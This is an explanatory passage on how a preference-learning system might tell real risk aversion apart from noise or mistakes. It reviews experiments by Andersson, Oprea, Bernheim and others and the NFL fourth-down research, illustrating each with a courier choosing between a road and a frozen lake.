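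Measurement error also cannot explain why tasks and self-reports agree so weakly. With reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.61, their correlation could be as high as 0.39, well above what either group found. Bagaïni and colleagues also examined why some pairs of measures agree better than others. Differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Whether the two measures were of the same type accounted for 7.5%, and whether they concerned the same area of life, such as investing or driving, accounted for 11.2%.

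Some evidence suggests that people have a general attitude to risk. Frey and colleagues extracted a common factor from the measures, and a person's score on it was very stable over six months, with a correlation of 0.85. But this factor came from the self-reports and the activities, and explained little or none of the variation in the tasks. This may be because each task calls for its own strategy or some arithmetic, or because the sums of money were too small to matter to the participants. Self-reports may agree with each other partly because people answer them all by recalling the same episodes from their lives.

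This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which relies on observed behavior, the kind of evidence that performs worst here. A long log helps, since measures with many items are more reliable than those with one. After a winter of deliveries, the learner may have a quite precise estimate of how the courier behaves at this lake, but the low correlations between tasks suggest that the estimate would be of little use for predicting the courier's behavior elsewhere. Asking the courier "how willing are you to take risks?" is easy and gives a fairly stable answer, but the answer would predict the choice at the lake only weakly.

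### Random answers that look like caution

Researchers often measure risk aversion with a *choice list*. Each row offers a safer and a riskier lottery, and the riskier one improves from row to row. People usually start with the safer lottery and later switch to the riskier one, so more safe choices suggest more caution.

Suppose a person whose true preference gives S safe choices in ten rows answers at random with probability e in each row. Half of the random answers are safe, so the expected number of safe choices is

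$$S\Big(1-\frac{e}{2}\Big) + (10-S)\,\frac{e}{2} \;=\; S + e\,(5-S)$$

If one answer in five is random, a person who would make 3 safe choices without error makes 3.4 on average, and one who would make 7 makes 6.6. Carelessness makes the first person look more cautious and the second less so. Both counts move toward 5, the average for someone who answers entirely at random.

Researchers expect people to be risk-averse and want to measure how much, so in many lists a risk-neutral person would choose the gamble in most rows. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera‑Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a list in which the gamble is always an even chance of $300 or nothing, and the sure payment rises from $0 to $190 over 20 rows. A risk-neutral person prefers the gamble in the first 15 rows. Someone who tosses a coin in every row chooses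 the gamble about ten times, as would a person who values it at less than $100 instead of its average of $150. A researcher who looked only at the number of gambles chosen would call the coin tosser clearly risk-averse.

Several studies had reported that people who do worse on intelligence tests are more risk-averse. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that these people were just answering more randomly, on lists of choices where random answers look cautious. To test this, they designed two lists, one where random answers should make people look more cautious than they are and one where they should make people look less cautious.

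In both lists, a coin toss decides the payoff of each lottery. In the first list, the safe lottery pays 30 or 50 Danish crowns, and the risky one pays 5 or a larger prize that rises from 60 to 220. A risk-neutral person makes 2 safe choices. In the second list, the safe lottery pays 25 or 45 and the larger risky prize rises from 40 to 215, but more slowly at first, so a risk-neutral person makes 5 safe choices. A mildly cautious person with utility x^0.75 makes 3 safe choices in the first list and 6 in the second. If one in five of this person's answers is random, the averages become 3.4 and 5.8, so the same carelessness makes the person look more cautious in the first list and less cautious in the second.

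Statistics Denmark invited a random sample of adults to take part online. About 11% responded, and 2,334 people completed the first experiment. A year later, 1,396 of them completed the second. According to the 2013 working paper, the researchers excluded people who chose the same side in every row, which left 1,756 people in the first experiment and 1,142 in the second. They measured cognitive ability with 20 puzzles that involved completing a pattern of symbols.

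The link did reverse: people with higher scores made fewer safe choices in the first list (correlation −0.073) and more in the second (+0.114). Among the 905 people who took part in both and switched at least once in each, the correlations were −0.120 and +0.084. Since the people and the puzzles were the same, a stable difference in risk attitude can't explain both signs.

These effects are small. A person whose score was one standard deviation higher made about 0.14 fewer safe choices in the first list and 0.14 to 0.2 more in the second. There was enough random answering to create a false link between intelligence and caution, but the experiment is not evidence that most of the caution in these lists was random.

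Andersson and colleagues then fitted a model with a risk attitude and a level of noise. When they let only the risk attitude vary with cognitive ability, people with higher scores appeared slightly less risk-averse. When they let the noise vary too, this difference shrank by half and was no longer statistically significant, while the noise fell clearly as scores rose. A small true link between cognitive ability and risk attitude remains possible. Other results held after the noise was allowed to vary, such as the finding that more agreeable people were more risk-averse. Older people answered more randomly, which had hidden that they were slightly less risk-averse than younger people.

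Mechera‑Ostrovsky and colleagues combined 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible link between cognitive ability and risk aversion. The links that individual studies had reported depended on whether random answers would raise or lower measured risk aversion.

Estimates of caution may depend as much on the method used as on the country studied. Economists often measure caution by γ in the utility function x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where 0 means risk-neutral and higher values mean more cautious. Andersson and colleagues estimated an average γ of 0.25 for Danish adults. An earlier experiment, also with a random sample of Danish adults, produced an estimate of about 0.7.

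The choice at the lake is like a single row of a choice list. Choosing by coin toss can't explain detours on 90% of trips. But if a courier detours on 40% of trips, a learner would need choices from other rows, such as the choice between the two ordinary roads, to tell mild boldness from frequent carelessness.

### When a noise model hides caution

A learner can try to separate caution from carelessness by combining a utility curve, where γ describes the caution, with the Boltzmann formula, where β describes the carelessness. Economists call this a logit *random utility model* and have used it widely. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, found a serious flaw in it. Once risk aversion passes a certain level, the model makes a more risk-averse person *more* likely to choose the risky option.

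The courier example has the same problem. Let a failed crossing pay 1 instead of 0, because the curve has no finite value at zero once γ is 1 or more. With β = 20, the model gives the following results:

| γ | Utility of road minus utility of lake | Chance of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.089 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.113 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.61 |

A courier with γ = 10 dislikes the gamble far more than one with γ = 2, but detours much less often in this model. As γ rises, the utility curve becomes so flat that all the utilities shrink toward zero. The difference in utility between the road and the lake shrinks too, so the formula gives the two routes nearly equal probabilities.

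This causes two problems for a learner. A detour rate of 86% fits both γ = 1.5 and γ = 3, which lead to different advice at other lakes. And at β = 20, no value of γ produces a detour rate much above 91%, so the model can't represent a courier who takes the road on 95% of trips. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the reversal occurs for every pair of gambles that risk aversion can rank, unless one gamble is better for everyone. It occurs with both power and exponential curves, and with both normally distributed and Boltzmann noise. For power curves, it generally starts sooner when payoffs are larger.

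They propose adding the noise to γ instead. In their *random parameter model*, the courier's caution varies a little from trip to trip, and on each trip the courier picks the better route for that day's γ. The two routes tie at γ ≈ 1.11, so the chance of the detour is

$$P(\text{road}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\lambda(\gamma - 1.11)\big)}$$

where γ is now the courier's typical caution and λ measures how steady it is. With λ = 2.5, the chance of the detour is 0.90 at γ = 2 and above 0.999 at γ = 5. More caution always means more detours.

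Apesteguia and Ballester applied both models to 7,928 choices by 253 Danish adults, the data behind the earlier estimate of 0.7. The average γ was 0.66 in the usual model and 0.75 in theirs. For the most cautious fifth of participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The estimated precision (the usual model's version of β) was 0.28 for the whole sample and 129 for the most cautious fifth in the usual model, but stayed close to 2.5 in their model, as one would expect if β in the usual model were compensating for utilities that shrink as caution grows.

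Andersson and colleagues used another remedy, dividing each difference in utility by the gap between the best and worst utilities on offer. This works at the lake, where the adjusted difference rises from 0.13 at γ = 2 to 0.20 at γ = 5. But Apesteguia and Ballester point out that it can fail when there are more than three possible payoffs, and each row of the Danish lists has four. The reversed correlations don't depend on that model, so this doesn't affect the main result. The risk-sensitive learner of Singh and colleagues avoids the flaw at the lake by scoring both routes in units of payoff, so a lower α reduces the lake's score while the road's stays at 6. Apesteguia, Ballester and a co-author (2024) have since developed a related model for people who differ in their attitudes to both risk and delay.

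The random parameter model needs one addition before it can fit the courier's full log. At every value of γ, the courier prefers a guaranteed 8 to a guaranteed 6, so the model predicts that the courier will always take the better road, but the courier does so only 95% of the time. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest adding a fixed chance that the person picks the option they did not want, which is 5% based on the road choices. After correcting for these slips, the 90% detour rate at the lake implies that the courier prefers the detour on 94% of trips. With λ = 2.5, this gives a caution estimate of γ ≈ 2.2. The learner would need choices at several lakes to estimate λ as well, and it still has to assume that the courier slips as often at the lake as on the roads.

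## Tests of whether a cautious choice is a preference or a mistake

A courier with the parameter values Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 takes the road because they treat an 80% chance of success as 61%. A helpful machine should correct this distortion and cross the lake if it is a mistake, but stay on the road if it reflects how much the courier minds losing a parcel. Models of random slips cannot tell the two apart, because a mistake people make consistently in one direction looks just like a preference. Economists have tried to separate them with experiments, but disagree about what the results mean.

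### Gambles with the risk removed

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether people still look cautious when there is no risk. Participants put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. Under the *lottery* rule, a participant received the contents of one box drawn at random. Under the *mirror* rule, the participant received the total of all the boxes divided by 100, which is always $22.50. Someone who dislikes risk can reasonably value the lottery at less than its average payout, but valuing the mirror at less than $22.50 is a mistake.

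The lake's mirror would be a set of 100 boxes, 80 holding 10 and 20 empty, that pays the average of all the boxes for certain. That average is 8, so a courier who preferred the road's 6 would be making a mistake by any standard.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 sets of boxes under each rule. For most sets, they compared the boxes with a list of certain amounts that rose by $1 per row, and marked the row at which they would rather have the money. Their values for both lotteries and mirrors showed prospect theory's fourfold pattern and its extra weight on losses (loss aversion). The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion about 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in lotteries also tended to show them strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62). Only 14% showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors,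 the result expected if attitudes to risk caused them.

Difficult arithmetic does not seem to be the cause, since describing the sets with 4 boxes instead of 100 changed little. Oprea suspects that many people make a rough guess to avoid the effort of setting up the problem. When students did the tasks for five times the money, the fourfold pattern shrank under both rules, and it was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion was 54% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

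Oprea concludes that much of prospect theory's pattern arises because it is hard to work out what a gamble is worth, and that policymakers should not treat the pattern as what people want. He thinks the values people put on lotteries are unlikely to reveal their real attitudes to risk reliably, but he does not claim that people have no such attitudes. A learner that accepted this would use the 61% to predict what the courier will do, but not to plan on the courier's behalf.

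### Were the participants confused?

On the research-methods blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn summarized a 2025 critique he wrote with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. Before the tasks, Oprea's participants answered four multiple-choice questions about each payment rule, and 75% made at least one error. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued the mirrors at their true worth and the lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts. Many participants also gave values that made no sense, such as paying more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance. This happened with 21% of them, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

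Some participants probably mistook the mirrors for lotteries. Others may have answered carelessly, which pulls their valuations toward the middle of the list and is enough to create the fourfold pattern. On a list from 0 to 10, random answers average 5, which looks cautious when the lake is worth 8 but reckless when the ice holds only 10% of the time and the lake is worth 1. Carelessness distorts answers about mirrors equally, so it also explains why people who showed the patterns in one kind of task showed them in the other.

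Oprea (2025) answers in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the critics' result depends on using medians. Even among participants who made no errors on the questions, the mean value of every mirror in the main analysis departed from its true worth in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three quarters of individual departures went that way. Simonsohn (2025) replies in *“Complexity” 2* that almost none of these participants gave values near the means. For the mirror of a 10% chance of $25, only about 3% did.

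The typical courier can make no mistake even when most of the mistakes that do occur are cautious. Suppose that out of ten couriers, six value the lake's mirror correctly at 8, three value it at 5 and one values it at 9. The median is 8, so the typical courier is correct. The mean is 7.2 because cautious mistakes are three times as common as mistakes in the other direction. The mean is useful for studying people's errors, but a learner trying to understand one particular courier should take into account that most couriers make no error here.

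Oprea also argues that the questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each wrong answer before moving on. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half between the first question and the last. Participants who made more errors showed stronger patterns in lotteries as well as in mirrors, which would not happen if they were only mistaking mirrors for lotteries, but would happen if they were filling in the lists carelessly. In the shorter *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea accepts that careless answers may be part of the explanation and says that mirrors were designed to measure this kind of behavior.

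The two sides therefore agree that careless valuation can look like an attitude to risk. They disagree about how common it was in the decades of experiments behind prospect theory. The 21% figure for incoherent participants suggests that Oprea's experiment had unusually many of them, which makes it a poor guide to how much of the older evidence is error.

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts Oprea's data but raises a separate objection, pointing out that Kahneman and Tversky never presented their theory as a description of rational choice. In 1979 they wrote that departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences", and they based the theory partly on how people perceive brightness and temperature, which involves no gamble. Finding the same pattern without risk therefore supports the theory. Wakker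 traces the confusion to the word "preference", which economists usually apply to any observed choice but Oprea reserves for what is good for the person.

This changes the practical advice little. Wakker too would remove the distorted probabilities before deciding what is good for someone, and cites a 2001 method for doing so. But even if people distort probabilities by mistake, some cautious choices may not be mistakes, so a learner needs a way to tell which ones are.

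### Three tests on the same choices

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three such tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. The tests are meant to identify improvable choices, which are choices that better reasoning would change. The researchers avoid the word "mistake" because a quick rule of thumb can be sensible for a busy person and still leave room for improvement.

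In the main experiment, 999 people each made 20 choices. In a typical risky task, they chose between a certain amount and a bag of tickets that paid $30 with a stated probability. The certain amount was always $1 above or $1 below the bag's average payout. With an 80% chance of $30, for example, the average is $24 and the certain amount was $25 or $23. A risk-neutral person or someone choosing at random would take the certain amount in half of the tasks. Unlike on a list, carelessness therefore cannot make people look cautious.

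People who filled in a table describing the options before each choice took the certain amount 74% of the time. Even if they always took it when it was the larger amount, they must have given up $1 on average in at least about 48% of the other tasks. The share of safer choices fell by 15 percentage points when the experimenters made both options risky by cutting all the chances of winning to a fifth, so that people chose between a 20% chance of $25 and a 16% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, this change should make no difference. Economists call the shift in choices the *common ratio effect*.

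**Checking understanding.** People filled in tables with the chance of drawing each color of ticket and what it paid, and an error in the table is a reason to distrust the choice. Those who filled in the table correctly took the certain amount 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who made errors. The common ratio effect was also larger with correct tables, at 15 points against 8. By this test, misunderstanding hides caution in these tasks rather than causing it. If about a third of the choices after a faulty table were coin tosses, that alone would lower the rate from 75% to 67%.

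The test misses some errors, though. Bernheim and colleagues also gave people *risk-free* tasks, in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, written as a formula such as 0.8 × $30, so one option was simply worth more. People chose the smaller amount in 11% of these tasks, and in a quarter of those cases they had filled in the table correctly. Some of them may have distrusted their arithmetic, because they leaned toward the option that needed no calculation. Risky choices probably involve more undetected errors of this kind. Adding questions would not easily catch them, because not knowing a gamble's average is a misunderstanding only for people who care about the average, and some people don't.

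**Asking about confidence.** After each choice, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. If low confidence is a sign of poor reasoning, the choices people doubt are more likely to be mistakes. In the group that filled in the tables only after making all its choices, people took the certain amount in 43% of the choices rated below 50 and in 78% of those rated 50 or higher. A learner using this test would therefore conclude that taking the risk was the mistake.

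Confidence ratings are hard to interpret because people mean different things by confidence. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 more people to rate eight possible reasons for their doubts. For 50% of the risky choices, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Only 22% had a top-rated reason that implied poor reasoning, such as not understanding the options or relying on a shortcut, compared with 52% of the choices that involved no risk. Asking more precisely how certain people were that they had made their best decision given their preferences raised the 22% only to 38%. If a courier who has just set out across the ice reports low confidence, the reason is probably the danger of the ice rather than doubt about the decision.

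**Matching patterns.** Oprea's method checks whether people behave the same way in a task where that behavior must be a mistake. In the group that filled in the tables afterward, people took the certain amount in 76% of the risky tasks and the matching option in 64% of the risk-free ones, where someone who calculated perfectly would choose it 50% of the time. The common ratio effect was also similar, at 17 points in the risky tasks and 14 in the risk-free ones. Taken at face value, these results suggest that caution is a mistake, whereas confidence ratings suggest it is a preference.

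The match weakened whenever people better understood the risk-free tasks. Bernheim and colleagues had them fill in the tables before choosing, reminded them in a red box that there was no risk, and ran a version with 1,200 people that closely followed Oprea's format and questions.

| Condition | Safer option, risky tasks | Matching option, risk-free tasks | Wrong answers, risk-free tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
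| Tables after all choices | 76% | 64% | 24% |
| Tables before each choice | 74% | 55% | 11% |
| Reminder that there is no risk | 77% | 56% | 20% |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 60% | 31% |
| Oprea's format with reminder | 76% | 53% | 27% |
| Oprea's format, people with no errors on the questions | 81% | 49% | 8% |

Caution in the risky tasks barely changed, while the matching pattern in the risk-free tasks shrank and, in the last row, disappeared. The tables show that people described 12% of the risk-free tasks as if they involved a gamble. In those tasks they chose the matching option 71% of the time, compared with 53% in the rest. They were applying their ordinary caution to a gamble that wasn't there, which isn't evidence that caution about a real gamble is a mistake.

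Similar choices in the risky and risk-free tasks would suggest that the risky choices are mistakes if people misread both kinds of task in the same way, took the same shortcuts or made the same calculation errors. Bernheim and colleagues found little support for any of these. After the reminders, 82% of people said they had done calculations in the risk-free tasks, but only 48% said they had in the risky ones. Their calculation errors did not favor either option. There was some evidence that people avoid an option whose value they have had to work out themselves, which may explain part of the remaining similarity.

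In these experiments, people who made errors on the training questions were slightly less cautious than others in the risky tasks. This seems to contradict Oprea directly, because in his data such people showed stronger patterns in lotteries. The designs may explain the difference, since careless answers on a price list exaggerate the fourfold pattern, while careless answers to balanced pairs pull the results toward 50%.

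The share of people who make a small sacrifice for safety in these experiments does not show how many would make a large one. Choosing the certain $23 over the 80% chance of $30 gives up an average of $1 out of $24, or about 4%, while the courier gives up 2 out of 8, or 25%. The tests also do not establish that a choice is sound. Bernheim and colleagues use them only to exclude choices from the evidence about what people want, and a choice that passes may still contain an error that nobody checked for.

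### When complexity is part of the preference

Some recent theories make the line between taste and mistake harder to draw. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, subtract a cost from a gamble's expected utility:

$$V(P) = \sum_x P(x)\,u(x) - c(P)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of prize x, u is the utility function, and the cost c depends only on the probabilities, not on the prizes attached to them. It is zero for a guaranteed payment. If the courier's utility is just the payoff, the lake is worth 8 − c, and the courier takes the road if c is above 2. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) uses a different measure of complexity and calls the dislike of complexity a "cognitive component of risk aversion".

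Whether a machine should respect this penalty depends on where it comes from. If the courier dislikes working out whether to cross, a machine that does this for them removes the penalty and should cross the lake. If the courier dislikes spending the morning not knowing how the trip will end, the penalty remains no matter who chose the route. The formula is the same in both cases. In its current form, it also can't explain errors about mirrors, because a mirror is a certain payment and so has no penalty.

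Enke and a co-author studied a million decisions in 11,000 choice problems and found that complexity also made choices much noisier, which can produce "spurious risk aversion". A learner that measures the courier's error rate on two ordinary roads and assumes the same rate at the lake may therefore underestimate the courier's mistakes there.

### Can well-understood caution be irrational?

Suppose the courier understands the odds, calculates correctly and still takes the road. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could then prove the courier wrong, since the only remaining criticism is that the courier has the wrong objective. How much a reasonable person may give up to avoid risk is then a philosophical question.

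On a view that goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, people should be cautious only because extra money is worth less to them the more they have. A courier who needs the first 6 units of pay to buy food has a good reason to avoid the lake, but one who would get equal use from every unit has no such reason and should cross it.

Many people believe that expected utility theory commits them to this view, because it has only one curve to describe both the value of money and the attitude to risk. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What’s in a u?*, show that it doesn't. They imagine a second good that serves as a yardstick. Its value to the person rises evenly with its quantity, and having more of it never changes which money gambles the person accepts. The amount of this good that the person would trade for a sum of money m measures the value of that money with no risk involved. Call it f(m). The utility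 function then has to take the form

$$u(m) = g(f(m)), \qquad g(x) = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha x}}{\alpha}$$

where α measures the attitude to "pure risk", and g(x) = x when α is 0. The condition on gambles forces g into this shape, because only exponential and straight-line curves keep the same attitude to a gamble when a fixed amount is added.

A courier for whom f(m) = m values every unit of pay equally. With α = 0.2, this courier still prefers the road. The cube-root courier could make the same choice with α = 0, only because extra pay is worth less to them. The amount of free time a courier would give up for a payment might roughly measure how much they value it. If both couriers would give up 10 hours for a payment of 6, the first courier would give up 16.7 hours for a payment of 10, and the cube-root courier only 11.9. This works only if every hour off is worth the same, which is doubtful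 for large amounts of time.

Expected utility theory therefore allows caution beyond the diminishing value of money, but it restricts the form. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that the restriction is too tight. In her risk-weighted theory, a person has utilities and beliefs, and also decides how much the better outcomes should count compared with the worse ones. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

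$$u(\text{worse}) + r(p)\,\big[u(\text{better}) - u(\text{worse})\big]$$

where p is the chance of the better outcome and r is a function that rises from 0 to 1. With more outcomes, each further improvement is multiplied by r of the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) is below p, the person gives extra weight to how badly things could go. CVaR is a special case, with payoffs as utilities.

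Let r(p) = p³ and let utility equal the payoff. A courier with Buchak's weights then values the lake at 0.8³ × 10 = 5.12 and takes the road. The cube-root courier values the lake at the same certain amount, and the two agree about every gamble that pays a prize or nothing. They choose differently once every trip also pays a flat bonus of 100. The cube-root courier then crosses the lake, but the courier with Buchak's weights stays on the road, valuing the lake at 105.12 and the road at 106.

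The main objection to Buchak's theory is that it lets irrelevant outcomes affect a choice. Suppose the courier must name a route before the company tosses a coin. On heads there is a delivery, and on tails the courier stays home and collects a fixed fee. The fee is the same for either route, so it seems to give no reason to prefer one. For the courier with r(p) = p³, however, it matters:

| Fee on tails | Value of planning the road | Value of planning the lake | Plan |
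|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.31 | road |
| 12 | 6.75 | 7.54 | lake |

With a fee of 12, this courier plans to cross but then wants to switch to the road if the coin lands heads. Under expected utility, the fee adds the same amount to both plans, so it never changes the choice. Most people seem to like this feature. Dong and Mononen cite a 2022 study by Nielsen and Rehbeck in which 82% of participants wanted their choices to follow a rule of this kind. Buchak answers that the outcomes of a gamble matter together. Losing a parcel is a worse prospect when it is one of several poor outcomes than when it is a rare exception, and a person may reasonably care about that.

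Expected utility has its own problem, because Rabin's argument about small and large gambles applies to the courier with α = 0.2. Buchak's weights avoid this problem, at least if the courier considers each gamble separately from other risks.

Detouring all winter is hard to justify under either theory if only the winter's total pay matters. If the ice breaks or holds independently each time, 100 crossings earn 800 on average, and 100 road trips earn 600. The chance that the crossings would earn less is about one in a million. A courier who saves all the pay until spring and still detours every day could probably choose better, even with a strong dislike of risk, but one who needs each day's pay for that day's food may have no better choice.

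### What a learner could use

A designer could offer the courier a choice between a plain 6 and the lake's mirror, which is a certain payment of 8 described using 80 full boxes and 20 empty ones. If the courier takes the mirror 92% of the time, the slip rate is 8% for a problem about as complicated as the lake, compared with 5% on the two ordinary roads. With an 8% slip rate, a detour rate of 90% means that the courier prefers the road on about 98% of trips, compared with 94% if the slip rate were 5%. If the courier mostly refused the mirror too, the learner should first check that the courier knew the payment was certain.

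The mirror might still understate the mistakes made at the lake, because risk itself can make a problem harder to think through. Oprea cites a 2019 experiment by Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa in which people made a common bidding error about 20 percentage points less often once the risk was removed.

Questions about the facts are easy to ask and would catch several of the other explanations for the detours. The courier might say that the ice holds half the time, which would reveal a false belief, or that a lost parcel brings a fine, which would reveal a cost the learner had missed. A confidence rating would be of little use without a follow-up question about the reason for any doubt. A learner should not use the rating to set β, because the learner would then treat the courier's crossings as careless just for being risky.

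The experiments give a learner no reason to treat caution as a mistake by default, because the people who best understood the tasks were at least as cautious as the others. But the experiments involved thousands of strangers and prizes of $30, so their result can only be a starting assumption about one courier. The learner also can't use it to choose between Bernoulli, expected utility and Buchak when the courier understands everything and still takes the road. The learner can show the courier the two winter totals, 800 and 600, and ask again. If the courier starts to cross, the earlier detours were improvable by the courier's own standards. If the courier still prefers the road, none of the three tests gives the learner a reason to overrule that choice.

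## Football coaches on fourth down: one record, two readings

Experiments with strangers and $30 prizes don't show how experts choose when a lot is at stake. American football has a long public record of such choices. Its coaches have called safer plays than statistical models rate as best, and researchers have explained these decisions both as damaging errors and as a preference for safety. Later studies found that the models rated some bold plays too highly.

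### The choice on fourth down

The team with the ball tries to move it down a field 100 yards long and over the other team's goal line. It has four attempts, called downs, to gain ten yards, and whenever it gains them it gets four more. If it is still short after three attempts, the coach has three options:

- go for it, which means trying to gain the remaining yards with an ordinary play
- try a field goal, a kick between two posts that is worth three points and works only from fairly close
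- punt, which means kicking the ball far down the field to the other team

"Fourth and 2" means fourth down with two yards to gain. A team that goes for it and succeeds keeps the ball and may score a touchdown, usually worth seven points. If it fails, the other team takes over at that spot, often close to scoring. Like the courier's choice of road, kicking gives up a larger prize to avoid a bad outcome.

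### The kicks as errors

In *Do Firms Maximize?*, Romer (2005) used the first quarters of 732 National Football League (NFL) games from 1998 to 2000, when the score and the clock matter least, to estimate how many points each position on the field is worth. Having the ball one yard from a team's own goal line was worth an estimated −1.6 points, and having it one yard from the opponent's was worth 5.55. Romer valued kicks using the results of actual kicks. Teams rarely went for it on fourth down, so Romer valued that option using third-down plays, calculating what each result would have been worth one down later.

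The clearest case is fourth down two yards from the opponent's goal line. A field goal is almost certain and is worth 2.4 points, after subtracting the value of the kickoff that gives the other team the ball. A touchdown is worth 6.4 on the same basis. A failed attempt is still worth about 1.5, because the other team then starts two yards from its own goal line. With a 45% chance of success, trying for the touchdown averages 0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5 ≈ 3.7 points. It would be better than kicking with any chance of success above about 18%. Teams faced this choice nine times and always kicked, which lowered their chance of winning by about three percentage points.

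Teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs when going for it was better, or 90%. Careless coaches would also have gone for it when kicking was better, but teams did so on only 9 of 1,604 such occasions. Romer estimated that bolder choices would win a team about one more game every three seasons. Yam and Lopez (2019) compared teams that kicked with teams that went for it in similar situations. They estimated that caution lost a team about 0.4 wins a year, according to *Simulation-Based Decision Making in the NFL using NFLSimulatoR* (2021).

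An ordinary dislike of risk doesn't justify these kicks. As with the tennis players, only winning or losing counts, so even a coach who dreads losing should choose whatever gives the best chance of winning. To prefer kicking, a coach would have to dislike swings in that chance during the game. On fourth and 1 between the opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines, a punt leaves a 51% chance of winning. Going for it succeeds 64% of the time, and success raises the chance to 57%, while failure lowers it to 47%. The average is about 53%, yet teams kicked about half the time. To be indifferent between punting and going for it, a coach would have to give a fall in the chance of winning about 2.7 times the weight of an equal rise.

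Romer considers this a very strong aversion, although it is not far above the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for losses of money. He does not decide between such a preference and the other explanation, which is that coaches want to win but rely on experience and intuition that mislead them.

### The kicks as a preference

In *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023) assume that the coaches chose optimally and ask what they were optimizing, an approach called *inverse optimization*. The researchers supply the value of each outcome in points and infer the risk measure.

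Their risk measure is a *quantile*. The τ-quantile of an uncertain outcome is the lowest value x for which the chance of getting x or less is at least τ. Someone with τ = 0.1 judges each option by a result near the bottom of its range, and someone with τ = 0.5 judges it by the median. The method picks the τ that disagrees with the fewest recorded decisions:

$$\hat\tau = \arg\min_{\tau}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[a_j \neq a^*_\tau(s_j)\big]$$

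Here $a_j$ is what the coach did in situation $s_j$, $a^*_\tau(s_j)$ is the option with the highest τ-quantile, and the bracket is 1 when the two differ and 0 otherwise.

At the lake, the τ-quantile for crossing is 0 when τ is at most 0.2 and 10 when τ is higher, while the road's is always 6. A courier therefore takes the road if τ is at most 0.2 and crosses the ice otherwise. The lower range correctly predicts the 90% of trips that took the road, while the higher range predicts only the 10% that crossed, so the method would conclude that τ is at most 0.2.

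In football, the quantile applies to the position right after the fourth-down play. Sandholtz and colleagues value that position as the points just scored plus the average points to come if both teams then play like the league average. They don't apply the quantile to the whole game because that would imply that coaches take the same attitude to every later decision, which the researchers find implausible. They estimate one quantile for each half of the field. With three or more regions, they could draw the boundaries so that coaches usually made the same choice throughout each region, and the data would provide little information about the quantiles.

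For the 2014 to 2022 seasons, the coaches' decisions fit low quantiles. This alone does not show a strong dislike of risk. On fourth down two yards from the goal line, an attempt fails 55% of the time, so even a coach who judged by the median would value the attempt at 1.5 points and the kick at 2.4, and would kick. Sandholtz and colleagues therefore fitted quantiles to the recommendations of a model that maximizes the chance of winning. The coaches' quantiles were lower than the model's in almost every comparison. The main exception was when a team was in the opponent's half with less than a 5% chance of winning, where coaches took about as much risk as the model recommended.

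Coaches took more risk in the opponent's half than in their own, and their tolerance for risk rose over the nine seasons, especially in the opponent's half. The model's advice also differed between the halves, even though the model's goal is the same everywhere on the field, so some of the difference may come from the method or the data rather than from the coaches. Coaches with higher quantiles also gained more points on fourth down, but the quantile accounted for less than 5% of the variation.

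The data can't distinguish between quantiles below 0.2, or between those above 0.8. If a coach already punts in every situation, a more cautious coach would make the same choices. Many estimates for a team's own half fall in or near the lower range, so they show that a coach was cautious but not how cautious.

Each reading depends on an assumption that it would need to prove. Calling the kicks errors means assuming that coaches want only to win. Sandholtz and colleagues assume that the kicks were optimal, so their method cannot detect errors. Suppose a coach wants only to win but believes that attempts on fourth and 1 succeed 35% of the time, when the true rate is 64%. In the example above, going for it is the better choice only if the chance of success is at least 40%, so this coach punts. The method would assign the coach a low quantile and misclassify a false belief as a preference for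 safety. The researchers accept that no quantile fully describes a coach's aims, which may include conforming to what other coaches do.

### What the coaches could see

Scientific American reports that coaches objected to Romer's findings, saying that averages miss what happens in real matchups. They were partly right, because the official record lists everything from an inch to just under two yards as "fourth and 1", while a coach can see the difference. Lopez (2019), in *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior*, used tracking chips to measure the exact distance each team needed.

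Teams that went for it on fourth and 1 typically needed 0.70 yards, and teams that kicked needed 0.98. With inches to go, teams went for it about 70% of the time and succeeded on 79% of those attempts. At the longest distances counted as fourth and 1, they went for it about 30% of the time and succeeded on 55%. Analysts had applied the success rate of the teams that went for it to the teams that kicked, which faced a harder task.

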